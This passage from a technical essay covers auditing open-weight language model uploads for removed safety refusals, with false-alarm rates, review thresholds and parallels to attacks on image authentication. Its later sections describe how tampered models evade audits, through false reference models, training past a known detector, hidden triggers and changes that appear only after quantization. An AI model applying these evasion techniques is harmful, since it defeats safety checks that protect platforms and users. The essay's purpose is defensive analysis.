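*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …,

where each *w* is the share of one kind in the test set and each *f* is the false-alarm rate for that kind. Hurtado's 14% combines 12% for the 26 fine-tunes, 22% for the nine merges and zero for the two general instruction-tuned models.

The set contained no quantized copies and no models trained to refuse more, so it did not cover two of the six test cases, the hobbyist's 4-bit copy and the school's stricter model. Including quantized copies would probably lower the false-alarm rate, because rounding barely affects either signal. If they made up half the harmless uploads and the audit flagged 1% of them, the rate would fall from 14% to about 7%. Including models trained to refuse more would probably raise the rate, and Hurtado acknowledges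 that the published figure is optimistic for this reason. If they made up a tenth of the harmless uploads and the audit flagged half of them, the rate would rise to about 17%.

Medical researchers call this kind of problem spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies that recruit patients and healthy volunteers separately tend to get the sickest patients and the healthiest volunteers, which makes a test look better than it is. It cites a review of 184 studies, which found that this design tended to overestimate a test's performance threefold compared with recruiting everyone from one population.

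The tampered models in Hurtado's set may also be unrepresentative. Two thirds of the uncensored repositories on Hugging Face are compressed copies, in which rounding can hide the edit from the weight signal. On the original test, the activation gap alone caught 63% of the tampered models at a cutoff of 0.5. If the audit caught 63% of the compressed copies and 90% of the rest, it would catch 72% overall.

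The best remedy would be to test a random sample of recent chat-model uploads for lost refusals. But at a base rate of 1%, 5,000 uploads would contain only about 50 tampered models. It would take less testing to collect the tampered models separately and use random sampling only for the harmless ones.

A representative harmless set would include quantized copies made with all the common recipes and bit widths, adapters of various ranks combined with their original models, and full fine-tunes for other languages and for specialist subjects such as medicine. It would also need some pruned models, models trained to refuse more, and derivatives of derivatives. Merges made up 24% of Hurtado's harmless set, but Laufer and colleagues found them considerably rarer than other derivatives across the hub. However, Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common among language models as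 in computer vision.

The right proportions depend on who suffers from the false alarms. A platform concerned about its reviewers' workload should count uploads. Adapters would then dominate the set, since they make up 70% of the Qwen derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly*. Such counts may miss many derivatives, because fewer than 30% of models on the hub name a parent, according to Horwitz and colleagues. Downloads are a better guide to how many users would lose access to a harmless model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 21% of downloads to models fine-tuned directly from an original, 16% to models with continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of general text) and 4% to quantized copies.

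Someone also has to decide what makes a model in the set harmless. Hurtado chose the 37 models by type of modification. If one of them had lost its refusals by accident, like the retailer's model, flagging it would count as a false alarm in that test but a correct detection under a definition based on behaviour.

### Matching the threshold to the consequences

When a flag only prompts a review, as Hurtado recommends, a false alarm takes somebody's time but does not block a release. Smits similarly thinks that Youden's J makes sense for screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor. A company checking a single model is in a similar position, because it can run more tests before deciding whether to install it.

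The workload can still be large. About 200 new Qwen derivatives appear each day. If two of them had lost their refusals and the platform could scan all 200, it would get about 22 false alarms a day from this family alone. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each would need 11 hours to check them. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting this kind of workload and considering the ROC curve only up to a false-alarm rate that people can handle.

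When a platform blocks uploads automatically, the burden shifts to the uploader, whose product or research project may depend on the model. With the audit's held-out rates and a base rate of one in 100, a platform would block about twelve harmless models for every tampered one. This would be better than blocking nothing only if a miss were at least twelve times as bad as a wrongful block. Some platforms might accept that tradeoff for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but few would for one that writes rude jokes.

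A legal finding, such as a ruling that an uploader broke a licence, needs much stronger evidence. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. Even if one upload in ten had been tampered with, a flag from this audit would be correct only 48% of the time, so it would not meet that standard by itself. The uploader's own description of the model, or a test of the model's replies, could provide the additional evidence needed.

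The published detection rate may also be a poor guide to disputed cases. *Methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises research that tested police methods for recognising drug use only on drivers already arrested as impaired. Hurtado's tampered models were similarly clear cases, because they were publicly available uncensored models that a separate safety classifier had confirmed as unsafe. A court would be more likely to see a model whose maker denied removing anything.

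### Two-stage checks and undecided verdicts

A platform can reduce false alarms by running a second test on the models that the first one flags. Suppose an audit of 10,000 uploads flags 90 tampered and 1,089 harmless models, and the platform then tests how the flagged models reply to harmful requests. If the second test confirms 95% of the tampered models and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones, about 86 tampered and 22 harmless models remain flagged. The share of flagged models that are tampered rises from 8% to about 80%.

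Repeating the audit would not have this effect, because each model would get much the same score again. The second test has to use different evidence, and the calculation assumes that the two tests err independently. The 2% may also be optimistic. When Hurtado ran a second safety classifier on the replies of 59 models, it disagreed with the first on four of the models.

The second test can be quick. Messenger sent each model 20 harmful requests, which took two to three minutes per model on a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, testing all 1,179 flagged models would take between 39 and 59 hours on one card. Twenty requests are enough to detect most abliterated models, but not a small drop in refusals.

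The second test can't catch tampered models that the first one missed, so the first threshold should be fairly low. In the earlier table, the lowest threshold would send 4,384 models to the second test but miss only two of the 100 tampered ones.

Some models will still have scores that don't support a clear verdict. The warning band in Messenger's scanner, from 2.0 to 3.5, is too narrow to catch these reliably, because the typical confidence interval for a score is more than twice as wide. A model that scores 2.75, in the middle of the band, could easily have a true separation that calls for a pass or a critical rating. A more cautious rule would give a definite verdict only when the whole interval is on one side of the threshold.

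The limits of an undecided band can also come from costs. Let *p* be the chance that a model is tampered with, given its score. If a review always reaches the right answer, the cheapest policy is to

- accept the model if *p* is below (cost of a review) / (cost of a miss)
- block it if *p* is above 1 − (cost of a review) / (cost of a wrongful block)
- review it otherwise.

Suppose a wrongful block is 20 times as bad as a review and a miss is 200 times as bad as a review. The platform should then accept models with a *p* below 0.5%, block those above 95% and review the rest. At a base rate of one in 100, it would accept the models that Hurtado's audit did not flag and review those that it did. At one in ten, even an unflagged model would have a *p* of about 1.2%, so the platform should review every upload. A flag from the audit alone would not justify blocking a model at either base rate.

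The specification also has to state what happens to a model while it is under review. A public hub might leave the model available with a notice, since most models under review will turn out to be harmless. A hospital choosing a model for its patients could wait for the review to finish or use another model.

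## Harmful changes made to look like permitted ones

The published error rates for detectors of refusal removal come mostly from models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything, and often put "uncensored" in the name. Somebody who does want to pass a check can read the specification and look for the most harmful model it accepts. If *h*(*W*) is the harm that a model with weights *W* could do, and *V* is the set of models that the check accepts, the worst result this person can achieve is

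max *h*(*W*) over all *W* in *V*.

Adding models to *V* can raise this maximum but never lower it, because every tolerance added to spare honest people a false alarm also gives an adversary more models to choose from.

Such attacks have a long history in image authentication. Many target SARI, a system Lin and Chang built on their proof that JPEG compression cannot reverse the order of two coefficients.

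### Erasing objects inside the margin

SARI's verifier ignores any pair of coefficients whose difference is smaller than the margin *M*, so a forger can paint smooth background over an object undetected. Maeno and colleagues call this a security hole. The edit is easiest on scanned documents, which already have a uniform background and are often needed as evidence. For the same reason, a forger can add a very faint object to a plain background.

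Their first repair, random bias, replaces the fixed comparison with zero by a comparison with a secret random threshold *B*, different for each pair. If *d* is the original difference, the publisher records *s* = 1 when *d* ≥ *B* and *s* = 0 otherwise. The verifier, who knows the thresholds, computes the new difference *d*′ and rejects the pair if

- *s* = 1 and *d*′ − *B* < −*M*, or
- *s* = 0 and *d*′ − *B* > *M*.

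Suppose the margin is 4 and a pair on the edge of a printed letter has a difference of 70. Erasing the letter reduces this to 0. With a threshold of 0, the new difference is within the margin, so the pair passes. With a threshold of 5, the publisher recorded a 1, but the new difference is 5 below the threshold, which exceeds the margin, so the verifier rejects the pair.

Most thresholds don't catch the erasure. In the published tests, they ranged from −1.5*M* to 1.5*M*, which is −6 to 6 here. Only thresholds between 4 and 6 would expose the missing letter, which is one in six if they are evenly spread. But the forger has to get every pair past the check. If the pairs are independent, the check catches an erased area with nine pairs 81% of the time and one with thirty pairs 99.6%.

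The method works because erasing an object gives many differences nearly the same value. A single fixed threshold can miss all of these changes, but thresholds set at random values are likely to catch some of them. Even a forger who learned the thresholds would have difficulty, because keeping each difference on the right side of its own threshold would add visible noise to a background that should look smooth.

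Random bias also has the drawback of needing a larger margin. In exact arithmetic, compression can't reverse a comparison with zero, so the original scheme needs a margin only for the imprecision of real software. But compression can reverse comparisons with other numbers. Rounding with a step of *Q* moves each coefficient by up to half a step and their difference by up to *Q*, so the margin has to be about *Q* to rule out false alarms from compression.

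The second repair adds detail by recording whether each pair's difference is strongly negative, near zero or strongly positive. The verifier accepts a neighbouring category only where compression could have caused the change. To keep the signature short, the program combines nine pairs into one 9-bit code. Nine pairs have 19,683 possible combinations but only 512 codes are available, so some combinations share a code and an altered block can occasionally pass by coincidence. The program gives the most common combination its own code and groups the rarest ones about 80 to a code.

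The two repairs raised detection rates overall and revealed three deletions in one photograph that the original scheme had missed. When a forger replaced one flat area with another, the repairs detected only the borders of the replaced area, because the difference between two coefficients inside a flat area is the same before and after the replacement.

### Changing a picture without changing any comparison

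The histogram attack needs no knowledge of the secret pairs. As Wu, Zhu and colleagues explain in *New Attacks on SARI Image Authentication System* (2004), it changes the coefficients while preserving their order and mean. Suppose the coefficients at one position in four blocks are 5, 20, 35 and 60. Changing them to 20, 25, 30 and 45 keeps the mean at 30 and leaves every comparison the same, whichever blocks SARI paired.

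This weakness is in the property that SARI measures, so secrecy can't fix it, but a more informative measurement helps. In the same example, the difference between the last two blocks shrinks from 25 to 15, so comparing it with a threshold of 20 would give a different answer, and the verifier would detect the change if the margin were below 5. Wu and colleagues propose their own fixes. *On (In)security of "A Robust Image Authentication Method"* (Uehara and Safavi-Naini, 2002) describes several other ways to construct fraudulent images that pass, and modifications to stop them.

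### Finding the secret pairs

Another attack works when a publisher authenticates several pictures with one key. In *On the security of the SARI image authentication system*, Radhakrishnan and Memon (2001) found that an attacker who knows the recorded bits for very few of these pictures can get arbitrary pictures accepted under that key without learning it.

By a rough count, two pictures would be enough to identify nearly every pair of blocks, if the recorded bits are independent. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 4,096 blocks, so each block has 4,095 possible partners. Suppose the system records ten bits per pair and the attacker knows which bits belong to which block. A wrong partner matches each bit about half the time, so one picture leaves an average of about four wrong candidates per block (4,095/2¹⁰). A second picture, with the same pairs and ten new bits, reduces that to about 0.004.

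Radhakrishnan and Memon suggested ways to strengthen the system. The most direct fix is to use new pairs for each picture, for example by computing them from the key and a serial number. The attacker then has only ten bits about any pair and can't combine evidence from different pictures.

New pairs don't help against an attacker who can keep querying the verifier about the same picture. Wu and colleagues describe an oracle attack in which the attacker works out the pairs from one authenticated picture and the verifier's responses. *Fault-induced attack on semi-fragile image authentication schemes* (2003) describes an attack of the same kind, in which the attacker damages an authentic picture, submits it and infers from the response which coefficients the scheme compares. An attacker who knows the pairs can forge pictures in an innocent person's name.

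Hiding the location of the damage is not enough to prevent this. Another paper by the same team, *Efficient Oracle Attacks on Yeung-Mintzer and Variant Authentication Schemes*, attacks a fragile watermark using a verifier that returns only a yes or a no. If each answer can rule out half of the remaining candidates, an attacker needs 12 answers to find one block's partner among 4,096 blocks, and fewer than 25,000 to find all 2,048 pairs. At ten queries a second, this would take about 41 minutes. A limit of 100 queries a day would extend it to eight months, though an attacker could open more accounts.

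It is hard to limit queries while letting everyone check an image. Rey and Dugelay (2002), in *A Survey of Watermarking Algorithms for Image Authentication*, argue that only the author should be able to protect an image but that any user should be able to verify it. An ordinary digital signature achieves this, because the public key can't be used to sign. A check based on secret test points doesn't, because a forger can extract the secret from a program that contains it. The owner can share the secret with a few trusted verifiers or run a verification service, but a forger can query such a service to carry out an oracle attack.

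### Assembling a forgery from genuine parts

Some watermarks protect each block of a picture separately, so that a verifier can show where somebody changed it. *Counterfeiting attacks on oblivious block-wise independent invisible watermarking schemes* (Holliman and Memon, 2000) shows that an attacker can transfer such a watermark to another picture without the key. Each block copied from an authentic picture still passes verification on its own. With enough pictures protected by one key, a forger can choose the blocks that best match a new scene and assemble them into a picture of it.

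Rey and Dugelay describe a related attack, the collage attack, which replaces each pixel of a forged picture with the closest value found at the same position in a collection of authenticated pictures. The main difficulty is getting a varied enough collection. If the values at a given position were spread evenly from 0 to 255, a hundred pictures would typically include a value within about one brightness level of the one the forger wanted.

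Including a block's position in its watermark stops a forger from moving it within the picture, but not from swapping it for the block at the same position in another picture. *Security of fragile authentication watermarks with localization* therefore proposes a scheme in which each block also carries the identity of the picture and the author. Celik, Sharma and colleagues (2001) sign blocks of several sizes, from small ones up to the entire picture. The small blocks show where an edit is, and the signature on the whole picture exposes any mosaic of blocks from different pictures. If somebody crops the picture, a verifier can still search for smaller blocks that are intact.

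The same mistake is possible with models. Suppose a platform keeps a list of digests of individual matrices from approved models and accepts any model made entirely of listed matrices. Somebody could combine layers from several approved models into an untested model, and it would pass. A signed manifest of all the files prevents this by binding the weights to each other and to the tokenizer and conversation template. A platform that limits how much each matrix can change needs a similar check on the complete model, because several permitted changes can be harmful together.

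### Letting the uploader choose the reference model

Most definitions of tampering compare a derivative with a reference model *W*₀, whether they measure weight distance, compliance or the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. If the uploader can choose *W*₀, they can submit a harmful model as its own reference. The weight change is then zero and the compliance rate and separation are identical, so the model passes however harmful it is.

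Hurtado tested less obvious versions of this on the two-signal audit. Naming an already abliterated sibling as the reference got both models tried past the audit, with no further training. Their activation gaps were 69% and 73% of the false reference's, and that signal alone would flag a model only if its gap fell to 50%. The difference in weights was also small.

Using the wrong reference by mistake did much less harm to the audit. When Hurtado compared an abliterated chat model with the base model from before its instruction training, the share of the weight change in its largest term fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still caught the abliteration. Removing the refusals remained the dominant concentrated change, even though the comparison now also included everything the instruction training had altered. The audit can therefore tolerate a slightly wrong reference as long as that reference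 is clean.

Verifiers can guard against this by getting the reference from the publisher, through a signature or hardware that attests to how the model was trained, and refusing references supplied by uploaders. A false declaration then fails the signature check. Hurtado also suggests auditing the reference itself, which might expose an abliterated model presented as an original, but has not tested this.

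Many originals are unsigned. For those, a hub could record each file's digest when it first appears under the publisher's account. This would stop later uploaders from substituting another file, though it would not prove that the original was safe. A hub could also identify a model's parent from its weights instead of relying on the label. Xu and Sheng did this reliably using refusal directions, though none of the derivatives' makers is known to have been hiding a model's origin. If a platform has no credible reference, it can still apply an absolute limit on compliance with harmful requests.

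### Training past a known detector

A genuine reference doesn't protect the audit from an owner who can retrain the model. Hurtado showed this with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights. Someone with full access to the weights and knowledge of the detector could train the model until both signals looked harmless. In a separate test, the safety classifier still judged the retrained model's replies to all 20 harmful prompts unsafe. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe replies could be as low as 83%.

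Evasion only slightly reduced the model's general performance. Its score fell from 59% to 58% on the MMLU knowledge test and from 57% to 51% on a set of school mathematics problems. Hurtado compares these losses to those of ordinary abliterated models, so a platform couldn't expect to detect the model by a poor general score.

This is one experiment on one small model, and evasion may be harder with larger models or other model families. The evasion also took deliberate effort. In six ordinary full fine-tunes of Qwen models, the weight signal stayed high even as the models lost their refusals. An audit that a determined owner can defeat may still catch most people who remove refusals with a standard tool, at least until someone adds the evasion to that tool.

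The evasive model's activation gap was 1.82 times the reference's, far above the value near 1 expected of an intact copy. The audit treats a wide gap as reassuring, but setting both upper and lower limits, as Messenger's second tier does, would have flagged this model. Such limits could also flag the school's stricter model, and they would not be a lasting defence, because an adversary who knew about them could aim for a normal gap.

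A test of the model's replies would have easily caught the same model, which is a good reason to use several kinds of evidence. Suppose three tests each miss 20% of ordinary tampered models. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. This calculation doesn't apply when somebody trains a model to pass all three. The protection then depends on whether any harmful model can pass them all, and how much effort it takes to find one.

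Adding a test can only shrink the set of models that pass, but some tests are more useful than others. A second measurement of the same refusal direction excludes almost no tampered models that the first one missed. Hurtado suggests also measuring whether a model internally recognises harm, which is represented by a separate direction from refusal and barely changes under ordinary training to comply. Replies to harmful requests are better evidence still, because to pass that test an adversary must make the model refuse at least the requests they expect the tester to use.

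That requirement gives an adversary a reason to use a hidden trigger, like the secret words in Qi and colleagues' backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo. An auditor comparing the weights would see that such a model had changed, but not what the trigger was.

### Changes that stay dormant until a permitted step

A harmful change may have no visible effect when a platform tests the model, then appear only after somebody does something the specification permits. For example, Bakman and colleagues' language models became misaligned after one harmless update. Quantization can also trigger a hidden change. It rounds many slightly different sets of weights to the same 4-bit file, so two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical. A model can therefore refuse harmful requests in its 16-bit form while its 4-bit copy complies.

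Someone can quantize a model without knowing that this will make it harmful. Suppose an attacker uploads a fine-tune with a change that stays dormant until the weights are rounded, and a hobbyist quantizes it with a standard program to run on a laptop, then uploads the result. Repeating the conversion would reproduce the hobbyist's file exactly, proving that the hobbyist followed the standard procedure, but the model would still be harmful. A platform that tested only the two uploads would find the fault in the hobbyist's file, although the attacker caused it.

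Starting from a publisher's signed original rules out changes that strangers made before quantization. For fine-tunes by other people, the main defence is to test the model both before and after the permitted step. A platform could quantize each upload with five common recipes and test all six versions. Messenger's twenty prompts took two to three minutes per model, so the five quantized versions would add 10 to 15 minutes of testing, plus the time for the conversions. The platform could also give a copy some light, harmless fine-tuning and test it again.

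An attacker could design the change for a recipe that the platform doesn't test. Whoever installs the model is best placed to catch this, because they can test the exact file with the software and settings that will run it. A safety result for the 16-bit file should not count for its quantized copies, even if the specification permits the conversion.

Somebody making a quantized copy could first add a little random noise to the weights, which might destroy a change that depends on which way each weight rounds. The noise could do little harm to a model without such a change, since Kaya found that random errors as large as those from rounding hardly changed compliance on average. Other people could still reproduce the file if its maker published the random seed, but publishing it before the model was final would let an attacker allow for the noise.

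### Whether the test can stay secret

The attacks on SARI suggest that a verifier should publish the tolerance but keep the test points secret. Honest people need to know what they may do to a file, but not which pairs of coefficients or which prompts the verifier will use. Keeping the test points secret is difficult for open-weight models.

There is no point in keeping a limit on the weight change secret, because the uploader can measure the change as easily as the auditor can. Secrecy would mostly inconvenience honest developers.

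A platform can keep its test prompts secret, at least for a while. Suppose it draws 200 prompts from a public pool of 2,000 and tells uploaders only whether they passed. There are about 2⁹³⁰ ways to choose the 200, and each result reveals at most one bit, so nobody could be certain of identifying the whole set in fewer than about 930 uploads. But an attacker may need to know only part of the set, and numerical scores would reveal more than pass-or-fail results. Drawing a new set for every upload would prevent an attacker from accumulating knowledge across uploads. The platform should draw each set after the uploader has submitted the final weights.

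Secret tests are harder for an honest uploader to challenge. A platform could publish a cryptographic hash of each prompt set before using it and release the prompts after retiring them. Anyone could then confirm that the platform had not chosen the prompts to fail a particular model.

Keeping the prompts secret would not have stopped the evasive model from passing Hurtado's audit. It passed even though it was trained with one set of prompts and refusal directions and scored on another, because it had learned to produce harmless-looking activations in general. Random thresholds make photographs harder to forge because getting past one threshold doesn't help a forger get past the next, but training can change how a model responds to a whole class of prompts it has never seen.

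The same ability to generalise makes secret prompts more useful in tests of behaviour. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests it has never seen is safe for those requests, so an adversary who passes the test this way gives up most of the harm. The adversary can still exploit subjects that the test leaves out, hidden triggers, and changes in behaviour that appear only after the model is modified again. A platform can make the first harder to exploit by testing a broad range of subjects and changing the prompts often, but keeping the prompts secret helps much less against the other two.
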